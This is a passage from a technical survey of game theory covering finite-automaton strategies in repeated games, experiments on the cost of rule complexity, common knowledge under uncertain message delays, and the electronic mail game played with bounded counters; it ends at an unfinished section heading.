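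In every equilibrium the two machines have the same number of states. The proof in *Complexity Considerations*, which follows a simplification by Michele Piccione, gives player 2 a machine with the same states as player 1's. In each state, it plays the move with the best long-run payoff for player 2, counting the current round and later ones, and then goes to the state that player 1's machine enters after that move. This is a best reply among all strategies, so player 2 never needs more states than player 1. By the same argument, player 1 never needs more than player 2.

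The earlier results carry over with small changes. If a player makes the same move in two rounds, so does the opponent. Each state comes up once, either in the opening or at one place in the cycle, so the place in the sequence of play is common knowledge here too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible payoffs now lie on a cross. One arm runs from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and the other is the line of payoffs from taking turns. Abreu and Rubinstein describe a "striking discontinuity", since an arbitrarily small cost removes all the payoffs off the cross, while a cost of exactly zero removes none.

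### What counts as a complex rule

All of these results depend on measuring complexity by the number of states. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, support this measure with a definition that does not mention machines. They count a strategy's different continuations, much as Neyman's survey does, and this number equals the size of the smallest automaton that can play the strategy. It also equals the size of the smallest information system the player needs to carry out the strategy, which ties complexity to what the player must be able to tell apart.

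Kalai and Stanford's count includes histories in which the player has broken her own rule, while the count in Neyman's survey leaves them out. For example, the strategy "always cooperate, but defect forever if I ever defect by mistake" has two continuations on Kalai and Stanford's count, but a machine that never makes mistakes needs only one state to play it.

In their model, a player's payoff does not depend on the number of states in the player's machine. They look at equilibria in which every player's plan is a best reply after any history, including histories that would not arise if everyone followed their plans. They find that, leaving aside exceptional cases, no player's complexity exceeds the product of the other players' complexities. For two players this means that both strategies are equally complex, as in Abreu and Rubinstein's game, but here the reason cannot be that players prefer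 machines with fewer states.

In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein calls the measure "fairly naive" and later "very naive", and notes that other measures might take account of the transition function. A machine with few states can still be hard to operate if it must react differently to each move. He also assumes that the cost of a state doesn't depend on how often it is used. In *Complexity Considerations* he argues that the model's dependence on the measure is a merit, because different situations make different things difficult.

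The same chapter describes a variation by Banks and Sundaram (1990) in which choosers care first about payoffs, then about the number of states, and finally about the number of transitions, the arrows in the machine's diagram. In the alternation, the Take state has two arrows, one for each move by the opponent. Since the opponent always gives on schedule, a machine that goes from Take to Give and back whatever the opponent does earns the same with one arrow fewer. But an opponent who faces such a machine can defect in every round and average 1.5. Equilibrium machines in this variation never react to the opponent's moves, so they cannot deter defection by punishing it, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players always defect.

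The finiteness of the machines matters too. Rubinstein's chapter cites Neme and Quintas (1990) for the case in which players may use infinitely many states but still prefer fewer. With long-run average payoffs, all the folk theorem payoffs are then possible in equilibrium again.

### Do people mind extra states?

Experiments can test whether people find states costly. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, paid people to carry out rules and then measured how much they would give up to avoid doing so again. His 275 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Santa Barbara, watched random letters appear one at a time and typed the letters that a rule required in response. One example is "choose x until you see b, then switch to y". They worked through 14 rules, each for 20 letters, and earned money only for perfect performance.

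Each subject then stated the smallest payment she would accept to use the rule in another series of tasks, instead of typing the same letter every time for $2. The computer drew a payment between $2 and $6 and assigned her the rule only if that payment was at least as high as her stated minimum, so she had no reason to misstate it. The amount by which her minimum exceeded $2 measures the rule's cost to her.

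| Rule | States | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grim's structure | 2 | $0.69 |
| Tit for tat's structure | 2 | $1.00 |
| Switch after seeing b three times, start over after a | 4 | $1.23 |
| Four states, each with its own instructions | 4 | $1.73 |
| Tit for tat's structure, written out with two duplicate states | 4 | $1.79 |

On average, an extra state added about 24 cents and an extra transition added about half that. Oprea estimates a positive cost of states for almost 90 per cent of the subjects who distinguished between rules. About 17 per cent gave every rule the same figure, and most of them never moved the slider from zero.

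This supports Rubinstein's basic assumption, but also his doubts about counting only states. Grim and tit for tat have two states each, but grim costs much less, partly because a person who has reached its D state can stop paying attention. The third rule in the table needs four states as an automaton, yet it costs far less than the fourth rule. Oprea attributes this to people keeping a count in their heads instead of passing through a separate state for each number. A person could count to the last of Neyman's ten rounds in the same way.

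The last rule in the table could be rewritten with two states, but subjects valued it as if it needed all four. The players who choose machines in Rubinstein's model always drop states they don't need. The comparison is not exact, because subjects kept passing through these duplicate states, whereas grim never reaches its D state when it plays against itself.

The cost of a state also falls with repetition. Among subjects who had made almost no mistakes, repeating one of the two most expensive rules ten times lowered its cost by 48 cents, the equivalent of two states. Replacing the letters with new ones while keeping the structure undid about half of this reduction. Hiding all but the latest letter did not change a rule's cost, so the difficulty seems to come more from working out what to do than from remembering what has happened.

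Unlike the subjects in Oprea's experiment, those in Banovetz and Oprea (2023), *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, chose their own rules. In each game, they chose repeatedly between two options. Whichever one a subject tried first always paid 65 points. The other paid a fixed amount that was equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100, and the game had a one-in-ten chance of ending after each choice. The best plan is to try the other option on the second choice and go back if it pays 0. An automaton needs four states for this plan if it picks its first option at random, because it must then record which one it picked. If it starts with the same option in every game, it needs only three states and earns the same payoff.

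In one group of 60, subjects had to keep track of their choices and payoffs themselves. In another group of 60, the screen showed what each option had paid. Only 35 per cent of the first group followed an optimal plan, against 72 per cent of the second. The first group lost about a quarter of the earnings available from optimal play. Many of its members never tried the second option or chose more or less at random, which takes one or two states. Banovetz and Oprea gave a third group the first group's task plus a distracting one, which slowed decisions but did not systematically change the plans people used. This suggests that the subjects were avoiding states in particular, not just reacting to a harder task.

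The subjects who played optimally come closest to Rubinstein's players. Among those who understood the instructions well, 75 per cent of the optimal players in the first group always started with the same option and so used three states. In the second group, where keeping track was free, 79 per cent used the four-state version. Both versions earn the same, so the first group saved a state without losing earnings, the only kind of saving the 1986 model allows. The larger number of subjects who gave up earnings for a simpler plan fit the broader preferences in the 1988 paper.

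Neither experiment was a game against another person. Banovetz and Oprea cite one that was, in which Jones (2014) found less cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas where cooperating takes more states than in ordinary ones. This indirectly supports state costs but does not test whether players drop a punishment they never need. Judging by Oprea's figures, they might drop it because even grim costs more to run than a one-state rule, or keep it because grim is the least costly of the fourteen and practice lowers the cost of running rules.

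## A message with an uncertain delay: common knowledge between local states

Rubinstein's machines have common knowledge of their place in the cycle because they change state at the same time. Machines that communicate by message change state at different times, which can prevent common knowledge even when no message is lost.

Two machines with two states each are enough to show the problem. The sender starts in Idle. It may send a single message, at any tick, or never send one. Sending the message moves it permanently to Sent. The receiver starts in Waiting and moves permanently to Received when the message arrives. A message always arrives exactly one tick after it is sent.

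Once the message has arrived, both machines know that the sender has sent it, but this never becomes common knowledge. The sender is in Sent both after the arrival and one tick earlier, when the receiver is still in Waiting. The receiver is also in Waiting when the sender is still Idle. Two steps therefore lead from a point where the message has arrived to one where the sender has not sent it.

A third state for the sender solves the problem.

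| Time | Two-state sender | Three-state sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending | Idle | Idle | Waiting |
| Tick of sending | Sent | Just sent | Waiting |
| All later ticks | Sent | Settled | Received |

The states Settled and Received always occur together, so from the tick when the message arrives, the two machines have common knowledge that the sender has sent a message. The sender needs a state that begins when the message arrives, but it does not need an acknowledgement.

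### One tick or two

Now suppose that the message takes either one or two ticks and does not include its sending time. Then no number of states is enough for common knowledge, even if both machines also count ticks from a common start. For example, suppose the sender sends the message at tick 1, it arrives at tick 3, and it is now tick 5.

- The receiver knows when the message arrived but not how long it took. It can't rule out that the sender sent it at tick 2.
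- A sender that sent at tick 2 can't rule out that the message arrived at tick 4.
- A receiver that got the message at tick 4 can't rule out that the sender sent it at tick 3.

The chain continues to a message that left at tick 4 and will arrive at tick 6. At tick 5 the receiver is still waiting, so it can't rule out that the sender has sent nothing. The chain has seven links, and each further tick adds two more. A machine's state can depend only on what it has observed, so no transition table can break any of these links.

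Van der Meyden's message that arrives at once or a second later is a case of the same kind. Halpern and Moses analysed another, with two processors called R2 and D2, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. Even a possible delay of a nanosecond rules out common knowledge.

They also point out that a shared clock and a dated message would solve the problem. Finite automata cannot store ever larger dates, but here they only need to know whether the date is even or odd. Suppose both machines can see a light that is on at even ticks and off at odd ones, and the message records whether the light was on when it was sent. If the light has changed by the time the message arrives, the message took one tick; otherwise it took two. The receiver can then wait one extra tick after a fast message, so that both machines enter a final state two ticks after sending. These final states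 occur only together, so the machines reach common knowledge using only a few states.

Without a shared clock, replies do not help. Suppose two machines exchange messages back and forth, and neither knows when the other was switched on. Compare two runs:

- In run 1, the sender's messages take one tick and the receiver's take two.
- In run 2, these delays are reversed, and the receiver was switched on one tick later.

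The sender observes the same things at the same ticks in both runs, because a round trip takes three ticks either way. The receiver observes the same things in run 2, but one tick later. Suppose some fact is common knowledge at tick 20 of run 1. The sender is in the same state at tick 20 of run 2, so the fact is common knowledge then too. The receiver's state at tick 20 of run 2 is the one it had at tick 19 of run 1, so the fact was already common knowledge at tick 19 of run 1. We can repeat this argument tick by tick back to the start, so the exchange has created no new common knowledge.

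Gonczarowski and Moses prove this for delays of any fixed but unknown length, as long as the round trip takes more than two ticks. If it takes exactly two, one can infer that each message took one tick, the shortest possible time.

### Why everyone must learn at once

As with the forgetful machines, each agent's local state determines whether something is common knowledge, so every agent's local state must change at the moment common knowledge begins. Halpern and Moses prove this for any notion of knowledge under which agents know only true things, and what they know depends only on what they have observed.

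They then show that a little uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge from arising. A system has temporal imprecision if, for every point, there is another possible point at which one agent is in its present local state and some other agent is already in the state it will have one tick from now. If a fact is common knowledge now, it is also common knowledge at that other point, because the first agent cannot tell the two apart. It is then common knowledge at the next tick, because the second agent cannot tell that tick from the other point. The same argument works backwards in time, so whatever is common knowledge at any time in a run was common knowledge at the start.

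All practical systems have some temporal imprecision, and so do people. When a father tells his children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, the children take slightly different amounts of time to understand him, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses add that, because internet delays vary, no new idea raised in a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends. Economists call this the Halpern–Moses problem or paradox, because people do make agreements and act on them.

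*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) argues that the infinite definition of common knowledge does not explain why it can be impossible to attain. For finite automata, finitely many levels of "everyone knows" are enough for common knowledge, but the impossibility results still hold, so the machines must fail to reach one of those levels.

### Coarser time and looser coordination

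One way to obtain common knowledge is to use a coarser model of time. If a single tick is long enough to cover every delay, the children all hear their father in the same tick and have common knowledge of what he said. Fagin and colleagues credit several earlier works, including *Formal common knowledge*, Robert Aumann's notes for a 1989 talk at Yale, with observing that whether common knowledge can be attained depends on how one models time. They add a test of when the coarse model is good enough, which is to write down what the agents are supposed to do and check whether they would still do it in the finer model.

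Suppose each child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what someone says. The children can still answer each question correctly, so the coarse model is adequate unless they must also answer at exactly the same instant.

When a message between two machines takes one tick or two, measuring time in coarser ticks does not by itself remove the uncertainty about when it arrives. If ten old ticks make one new tick, a message sent near the end of a new tick may arrive in that tick or the next. The uncertainty disappears only if the sender always sends early in a new tick, which requires the sender to share a clock with the receiver.

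The other solution is to weaken the definition of common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define a version in which, within some interval of length ε around the present, everyone knows the fact and knows that this same state of knowledge holds. R2 and D2 reach it as soon as R2 sends the message. In a still weaker version, everyone only has to know this at some time in the run.

These versions fit many practical tasks, but the operator "within the interval, everyone knows" can hold for both φ and its negation. The versions don't fix when each agent has to know, so everyone may know φ at one time within the interval and know that φ is false at another.

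### Naming the states in which each agent knows

Gonczarowski and Moses proposed a new definition of common knowledge in November 2023 and revised the paper in April 2024. Their definition allows agents to know at different times, which it specifies by local events or, for automata, by sets of local states.

Choose a set A of the sender's states and a set B of the receiver's states. For any fact φ, let F(φ) be the following fact about a whole run:

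- The sender is in a state from A at some time in the run, and whenever it is, it knows φ.
- The receiver is in a state from B at some time in the run, and whenever it is, it knows φ.

φ is common knowledge between A and B in a run if F(φ), F(F(φ)) and all further repetitions hold in that run. That is, the sender, when in A, knows that the receiver reaches B at some time and that, whenever the receiver is in B, it knows that the sender reaches A at some time, and so on, with each chain ending in φ. F(φ) is about a whole run, so it holds at every time in the run or at none.

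Take the two-state sender and two-state receiver, and let A contain only Sent and B only Received. Let φ be the fact that the sender sends a message at some time in the run. In any run where φ holds, the sender reaches Sent, the receiver reaches Received, and each knows φ there. Therefore F(φ) holds in exactly the runs where φ holds. Applying F again changes nothing, so φ is common knowledge between Sent and Received. The length of the delay does not matter, as long as the message is certain to arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a note that a pigeon takes seven or eight hours to carry.

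More states can still help, because they let the machines have common knowledge of more facts. The message's arrival is not common knowledge between Sent and Received, since the sender enters Sent before the message arrives. If the message takes one or two ticks, a sender with four states can count two ticks after sending and then enter a final state. The arrival is common knowledge between that final state and Received, but the machines still lack common knowledge of it in the older sense.

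The definition also works for machines that forget. The two bell-listeners lacked common knowledge that the bell had rung if one of them sometimes returned to Blank a tick late. But both machines enter Rung whenever the bell rings, and in that state each knows that the bell has rung. This fact is therefore common knowledge between their two Rung states, even though both machines soon forget it.

If φ is common knowledge in the older sense at some time in a run, it is also common knowledge under the new definition, with "φ is common knowledge" as each agent's local event. The two definitions coincide where knowledge does not change over time. Facts that contradict each other can't both be common knowledge between the same sets of states, because each agent reaches its set at least once and would have to know both facts there.

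### When states co-occur

Gonczarowski and Moses give an induction rule that avoids checking infinitely many levels one by one. If F(φ) holds wherever φ holds, then φ is common knowledge between A and B wherever φ holds. Applying F to both sides of the assumption shows that F(F(φ)) holds wherever F(φ) does, and so on for every level. This is the argument just used for Sent and Received.

The sets A and B co-occur if, in every run, either both machines reach their sets, possibly at different times, or neither does. Suppose φ holds throughout every run in which the sender reaches A. They also prove that A and B then co-occur if and only if φ is common knowledge whenever either machine is in its set. Sending and receiving co-occur exactly when delivery is certain. If a message might never arrive, there is a run in which the sender is in Sent but the receiver never reaches Received, so common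 knowledge between those states fails.

Fagin and colleagues had already called this condition eventual coordination in 1996 and linked it to the version of common knowledge in which everyone merely knows at some time. The new definition differs by naming the local events at which the agents have the knowledge, so one can prove things about what they do at those moments.

A third theorem describes common knowledge through chains, as in the older theory. Two runs are linked if some agent is in the same chosen state in both. A fact φ is common knowledge in a run if three conditions hold:

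- Some machine reaches its chosen set in that run.
- A and B co-occur in all the runs that a chain of links connects to it.
- φ is true in all those runs whenever a machine is in its chosen set.

For automata, this can again be determined from a finite graph. A line now joins two chosen states if some run passes through both, even at different times, whereas earlier the machines had to be able to occupy them at the same moment.

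Suppose the message is either "yes" or "no", and each machine has a separate state for each. The drawing has one line from Sent yes to Got yes and a separate line from Sent no to Got no, so the content is common knowledge. If the sender may later send the opposite message, some run passes through all four states and joins the two lines. Then it is no longer common knowledge between the pair of Sent states and the pair of Got states which message came first. But if A contains only Sent yes and B only Got yes, it is still common knowledge between them that the sender sends a "yes" at some time.

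### Agreeing at different times

A weaker definition of common knowledge is useful only if the usual consequences still follow from it. The best-known is Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. If two people start with the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge what probability each now gives to some event, those current probabilities are equal.

Gonczarowski and Moses prove the same for their definition, with two restrictions. One is that the event must concern the whole run, such as whether an oil field holds a certain amount of oil. "It is raining today" does not qualify, because a sender who writes on a rainy Monday can correctly give it probability 1, while a reader who receives the letter on a sunny Tuesday can correctly give it probability 0.

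The other restriction is that each person's local event may occur at most once in a run. A permanent state of an automaton, such as Sent, therefore doesn't qualify. The automaton needs a state that lasts a single tick, such as Just sent, and it may pass through at most one of its chosen states in any run.

To prove this, we group the runs in which the common knowledge holds by the chosen state that the first machine passes through. The first machine gives the event probability q in each group, so the event's probability over all these runs is also q. Grouping the same runs by the second machine's states shows that this probability is also the one the second machine gives the event, so the two machines' probabilities are equal.

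Without the restriction, the two machines can have common knowledge of different probabilities. Suppose there are three equally likely runs. The first machine passes through state a in runs 1 and 2, and through state b in runs 2 and 3. The second machine passes through state c once in every run. The probability that the current run is run 2 is 1/2 in a, 1/2 in b, and 1/3 in c. These probabilities are common knowledge between {a, b} and {c} because every run reaches both sets. Sorting the runs by the first machine's state fails because run 2 falls into both groups. A machine that remembered whether it had passed through a would know in b whether this is run 2, so the failure depends on forgetting.

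Agreement can also come about through conversation. In a 1982 paper, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described two people who take turns telling each other their probabilities, revising them each time, until the probabilities are equal. If the messages have uncertain delays, this exchange never produces common knowledge in the older sense, but under the new definition it does so after a finite time. Gonczarowski and Moses prove this for players whose messages state the time on the sender's own clock and quote the time on the last message received. From these times the players learn how long a round trip takes and roughly how far apart their clocks are. Only finitely many possibilities remain, so the players must eventually stop learning anything new. From then on, the two players have common knowledge of each other's future messages, each player at a particular reading of her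 own clock.

This theorem does not carry over directly to finite automata. Its players have complete records of what they have observed and clocks that never stop, and it places no limit on the delays or on the difference between the clocks. If both were limited in advance, the players would need to keep their records only for a fixed length of time, which a large enough automaton could do. Gonczarowski and Moses do not work out that case.

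### An attack that need not be simultaneous

Common knowledge matters most for coordination. In the coordinated-attack games that Gonczarowski and Moses study, two players, α and β, act over 100 periods, numbered 0 to 99. Each may launch an attack once and cannot take it back. The attack succeeds if conditions are good, α launches by period 49 and β launches by period 99. Each player gets 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if neither attacks. A failed attack is infinitely bad, so neither player will accept any chance of one.

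In their simplest example, α sees in period 0 whether conditions are good. β never sees this directly, and starts in period 0 or 1 without knowing which. Messages from α take 50 periods if β started in period 0 and 51 if β started in period 1. In the best equilibrium, α reports good conditions and launches, and β launches when the report arrives.

When α launches, β has heard nothing, and will hear nothing until α's deadline has passed. The fact that conditions are good never becomes common knowledge in the older sense, but it is common knowledge between α as she reports and β as he receives the report. The machines from the beginning of this section can play this equilibrium, with the sender launching in Sent and the receiver in Received. If conditions are bad, the sender stays in Idle.

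Gonczarowski and Moses show that common knowledge in their sense explains the best equilibrium in every such game, however the players get their information. Each player sends everything she knows in every period. She launches as soon as there is a pair of local events, one for each player, at which it is common knowledge between them that conditions are good and that each event happens by its player's deadline. No pair of strategies that never leads to a failed attack does better in any circumstances. If the penalty for failure is large but finite, a similar result holds with probable belief in place of knowledge.

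One half of the argument applies to any machines. Suppose two automata never take part in a failed attack. Let A be the states in which the first launches and B the states in which the second does. If one launches, the other must launch too, so A and B co-occur. They also occur only when conditions are good and the deadlines are met. By the co-occurrence theorem, these facts are common knowledge between A and B, however few states the machines have.

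The other half, that sending everything does at least as well as any other plan, requires players with a lot of memory. Because the game is finite, some finite automaton would have enough memory, but it would need a huge number of states, so the theorem does not identify the best play for small machines.

Another of their examples shows the role of memory. α's messages now take from 1 to 100 periods, with each delay equally likely, and β's take two or three, depending on when he started. In the equilibrium they describe, β replies to the report and launches only if it reached him by period 46 on his own clock, since only then is his reply certain to reach α by period 49. When conditions are good, the attack goes ahead about 46 per cent of the time.

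To follow this rule, β needs a separate waiting state for each of the periods 0 to 46 and one more for later periods. Alternatively, α could do the counting. If the reply came by period 49, she would launch and then send a confirmation, which would reach β by period 96, and β would launch on receiving it. This succeeds in exactly the same cases, and β no longer needs to keep time, but one machine still has to count to nearly fifty.

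### What the definition cannot do

The new definition removes the paradox from cases where people only need to act at suitable times, as they do in most agreements. It does not make simultaneous action possible. If the two players had to attack at exactly the same tick, without having agreed on one in advance, they would need common knowledge in the older sense, which uncertain delays still rule out, as Halpern and Moses showed.

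Common knowledge between local states also suits the assumption, which all the models of machine games in this literature make, that the choosers have common knowledge of the rules. If an organiser announces the payoffs and the limits on states by messages with uncertain delays, the rules never become common knowledge in the older sense. But as long as everyone is certain to receive the announcement before choosing, the rules are common knowledge between the local states in which the choosers select their machines.

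The agreement theorem is better evidence than the simplest generals example that the definition is not too weak, even though any message that is certain to arrive now creates common knowledge. No finite number of levels of "everyone knows" is enough for that theorem. Gonczarowski and Moses accept that one hardly needs the definition to see that the generals in their simplest example can attack. It is useful in games where the pattern of messages is complicated or unspecified.

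### Common belief at the moment of acting

Halpern and Moses had already tied knowledge to particular times in 1990, with a version in which every agent knows a fact when its own clock shows a certain time. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013), an earlier paper by Gonczarowski and Moses, describes work by Ido Ben-Zvi and Moses in which the agents know the fact at different times fixed in advance.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, developed the most closely related notion independently of Gonczarowski and Moses, at about the same time. They were studying joint action, which philosophers and computer scientists had long thought required common belief. In their counterexample, General Y sets traps behind an enemy camp and has to leave. She expects General Z, who does not yet know about the enemy, to arrive at noon the next day, and she leaves a soldier behind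 to tell him about the traps. At 11:30 she hears, wrongly, that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon and attacks, the traps stop the enemy's retreat, and the two generals have defeated the enemy together. They never both believed in the plan at the same time, because Z learned of it only after Y had given it up.

The beliefs that matter are those each general held when acting. Friedenberg and Halpern call a fact action-stamped common belief if each agent, whenever it acts as part of the group, believes the fact, believes that every other agent believes it whenever that agent acts, and so on. They prove that a fact is action-stamped common belief at every point of a system exactly when every agent believes it at every point where that agent acts. For automata, the relevant local events would be the sets of states in which each machine acts.

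Action-stamped common belief differs from common knowledge between local states in two ways. Friedenberg and Halpern use belief, which may be false, and Y needs this because she may be mistaken about what Z will do. Their condition also holds automatically for an agent that never acts, whereas Gonczarowski and Moses require each agent to reach its chosen states. Suppose a message may get lost, and the two machines' actions are sending and receiving it. In a run where the message never arrives, the receiver never acts, so the condition holds automatically for it. "The sender has sent a message" is then action-stamped common belief, but it is not common knowledge between Sent and Received.

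This leniency does less harm in joint action than it might seem to. There, the agents must believe that every member of the group does its part whenever it should. If the receiver's part is to act on a message that may get lost, the sender cannot be sure that the receiver will do so, and the condition correctly fails. The condition does not fail for facts about the message alone. Gonczarowski and Moses regard it as a merit that their own notion never holds for a message that may get lost, because the consequences of common knowledge also fail for such messages.

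## The electronic mail game played with counters that stop

If a message may get lost, common knowledge is impossible, both in the older sense and between sending and receiving. The standard example is Rubinstein's (1989) *The Electronic Mail Game*, in which two players' computers confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Gonczarowski and Moses distinguish this game from cases where common knowledge fails in the older sense but holds under their definition, because the usual consequences of common knowledge also fail in it.

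In Rubinstein's electronic mail game, the players can count any number of messages. A finite automaton has only finitely many states, so its counter must have a last one. Two automata whose counters stop can coordinate in cases where players who count perfectly never do.

### The game

Chance selects game a or game b, each with probability 1/2, and two players then choose between a safe action A and a risky action B. A always yields 0. B yields M if the game is b and the other player also chooses B, and −L otherwise, where L > M. The numbers below use M = 1 and L = 2, as in Lederman's *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017). Always playing B is not an equilibrium with these payoffs, but it is in Rubinstein's original version because the players can also match on B in game a there.

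Only player 1 learns which game it is. If it is b, her computer sends a message to player 2's computer. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, and each message gets lost with probability e. When the exchange ends, each player sees how many messages his or her own computer sent. The first few possibilities for e = 0.1 are as follows.

| Sent by player 1 | Sent by player 2 | Game | Probability |
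|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | b | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | b | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1 | b | 0.0405 |
| 2 | 2 | b | 0.03645 |

In any two consecutive rows, one player has the same count and so cannot tell the rows apart. These pairs form a chain from any row back to the first, where the game is a, so it is never common knowledge that the game is b.

### Exact counts never suffice

1. If player 1 has sent nothing, the game is a and she plays A.
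2. If player 2 has sent nothing, he gives probability 10/11 to game a. Even if he were sure that player 1 plays B in game b, he would expect −19/11 from B, so he plays A.
3. If player 1 has sent one message, either it got lost, with probability 10/19, or the reply did. If it got lost, player 2 has sent nothing and plays A. Player 1 can therefore expect at most −11/19 from B, and she plays A.
4. If player 2 has sent one message, he gives probability 10/19 to its having got lost. Player 1 has then sent only one message and plays A, so he plays A too.

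The argument continues through every count. At each step the earlier possibility has probability 1/(2 − e), which is more than 1/2 because the later one requires a message to arrive before another gets lost. The players therefore play A even after a thousand messages, however reliable the line is. If no message could get lost, they could play B whenever the game is b.

Each step also relies on one more layer of reasoning about the other player. Player 1 at count 1 must be certain that player 2 is rational, player 2 at count 1 must be certain that player 1 is certain of this, and so on.

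### Letting the counters stop

Each player now has a counter with states 0, 1, 2 and so on up to K. The counter moves up by one with each message the player's computer sends and stops at K, so the top state means "K or more". The computers go on exchanging messages as before. Dulleck (2002) reports in *The E-Mail Game Revisited* that Rubinstein had already pointed out that coordination becomes possible if there is a largest number of messages that players can recognise. The calculations in this section about stopped counters, extra states and their price were done for this report.

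Suppose both players choose B in the top state and A in every other state. The table shows whether either player would want to choose differently.

| Player and state | What the other player does | Expected payoff from B | Payoff from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in state K | B, unless her Kth message got lost | (1 − e)M − eL = 0.7 | 0 |
| Player 2 in state K | B for certain | M = 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 in state K − 1 | A with probability 10/19, otherwise B | −11/19 | 0 |
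| Player 1 in any state below K | A for certain | −L = −2 | 0 |
| Player 2 in any state below K − 1 | A for certain | −L = −2 | 0 |

If K = 1, player 2's state K − 1 is the state in which he has heard nothing, and B gives him −19/11. The first row matters most. Player 1 is in state K whenever the exchange reached her Kth message, whatever happened afterwards. The chance that this message was lost is therefore just e, and otherwise player 2 is in his top state.

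So this is an equilibrium whenever (1 − e)M exceeds eL, which with these payoffs means e below 1/3. Always playing A is also an equilibrium. Neither player can start playing B below the top state, because the induction for exact counts still works up to that state.

If player 1 knew that her count was exactly K, she would assign probability 10/19 to her Kth message having been lost. Her top state combines that case with the cases in which the exchange went further, and player 2 has reached his top state in all of those. Merging the counts therefore lowers the probability that her Kth message was lost to 1/10.

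### Common p-belief

Merging states cannot create common knowledge of a fixed fact such as which game is being played, and the chain back to game a remains here too. Merging does create common p-belief, an approximation to common knowledge that Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common p-belief if each player assigns it probability at least p, each assigns probability at least p to all of them doing so, and so on without end.

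Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) formally state a shorter test for common p-belief in *Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria*. An event is evident p-belief if, whenever it occurs, every player gives it probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief at a point if the point lies in such an event and, throughout that event, every player gives the fact probability at least p. When p is 1, common p-belief is in effect common knowledge.

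With the stopped counters, when both players are in state K, player 2 is certain that they are, because his counter cannot reach K before player 1's does. Player 1 gives this event probability 1 − e. Both know that the game is b. It is therefore common p-belief that the game is b, with p = 1 − e = 0.9.

When the players keep exact counts, no event within game b is evident p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. One player cannot tell the event's earliest row in the table from the row before it, which is outside the event and more probable. At that earliest row, the player therefore gives the event a probability below 1/2.

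Merging cells can destroy a player's knowledge of an event while leaving its probability high. The player knows the event only if it holds at every point in the cell, but its probability is an average over the cell, so many points where it holds can outweigh one where it fails.

B is the better choice for a player who believes the other will play B with a probability above L/(L + M), which is 2/3 here, and 0.9 is well above that. Morris and Shin (1996) describe a general result of this kind in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. If an equilibrium is strict when the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that each player would lose by switching, it remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are common p-belief for some p below 1. They also compare the endless confirmations with a simpler arrangement in which player 1 sends one message and player 2 does not reply. If the message arrives,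 it is common (1 − e)-belief that the game is b. Counters that stop at K = 1 give the same beliefs, even though the computers keep exchanging confirmations.

Common p-belief can't replace common knowledge when players choose from a continuous range of actions. In another example by Morris and Shin, two people want to meet on a street, preferably at a bar at one end in dry weather and at a restaurant at the other end in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. Each does best to stand at the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by probability. In dry weather, the first person therefore stands slightly closer to the restaurant than the second does after a dry forecast. But the second, who can't be sure that the forecast is right, must by the same reasoning stand slightly closer to the restaurant than the first does in dry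 weather. They can satisfy both conditions only by ignoring the weather and always meeting at the same spot. This problem doesn't arise with the stopped counters, because the players have only two actions and a small doubt is not enough to change which is better.

### One state more

Player 1 can improve on her equilibrium payoff if she can add a state, so that her counter stops at K + 1 while player 2's still stops at K. She can then tell when she has sent exactly K messages. In that case her expected payoff from B is −11/19, so she plays A and avoids that loss. When she has sent more than K messages, she is certain that player 2 is in his top state, so she plays B without risk. Adding more states would not raise her payoff further.

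| K | Chance that both play B when the game is b | Player 1's gain from one more state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.055 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.045 |
| 3 | 59% | 0.036 |
| 5 | 39% | 0.024 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.008 |

The gain is her expected gain before chance selects the game. The general formula is e(1 − e)^(2K−2)(L − (1 − e)M)/2. The table also shows that short counters work best, because the players coordinate only if 2K − 1 messages in a row arrive.

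Once player 1 has added her state, player 2 is at risk. In his top state he now expects 0.7 instead of 1, because there is a one in ten chance that his Kth message was lost and player 1 is about to play A. He gains by adding a state too, and then she gains by adding another. If the choosers can add states without limit or penalty, no pair of counters is stable, and their choice of machines unravels in the same way as play between exact counters.

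Limiting one player is enough to stop this. If player 2 cannot count beyond K, player 1 counts only to K + 1 and still prefers B in his top state. If player 1 cannot count beyond K, player 2 gains nothing by counting further.

A limit on the number of states, as in Neyman's model, has a slightly different effect from a limit on the highest count. Player 1 plays A both at 0 and at 1, so her machine can merge those two counts and use the spare state at the top. With two states each, the choosers then pick the same table for both machines:

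| State | Action | If a message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Wait (start) | A | Go |
| Go | B | Go |

Player 1 plays B after the first reply, when she is certain that player 2 is in Go. Player 2 plays B after the first message and expects a payoff of 0.7. If the game is b, they coordinate 81 per cent of the time. Player 2 would like a third state so that he could wait for a second message, but he is limited to two.

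Deducting a fixed amount from a player's payoff for each state can have the same effect as limiting the number of states. Player 2 would gain 0.0495 from a third state, so he does without it if the deduction per state is larger than that. The deduction must also be below 0.315, or he would give up his second state and always play A.

A vanishingly small fee per state, like the one in Rubinstein's 1986 model, does not stop a player from adding a state, whatever pair of counters the two use. The player who benefits from one more state always gains 11/70, or about 16 per cent, of his or her expected equilibrium payoff. If the fee is high enough to deter the extra state, that player can have at most six states beyond the first before the total fee exceeds the payoff. With counters that short, the gain from one more state is too large for a tiny fee to outweigh.

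### Losing count, and paying for messages

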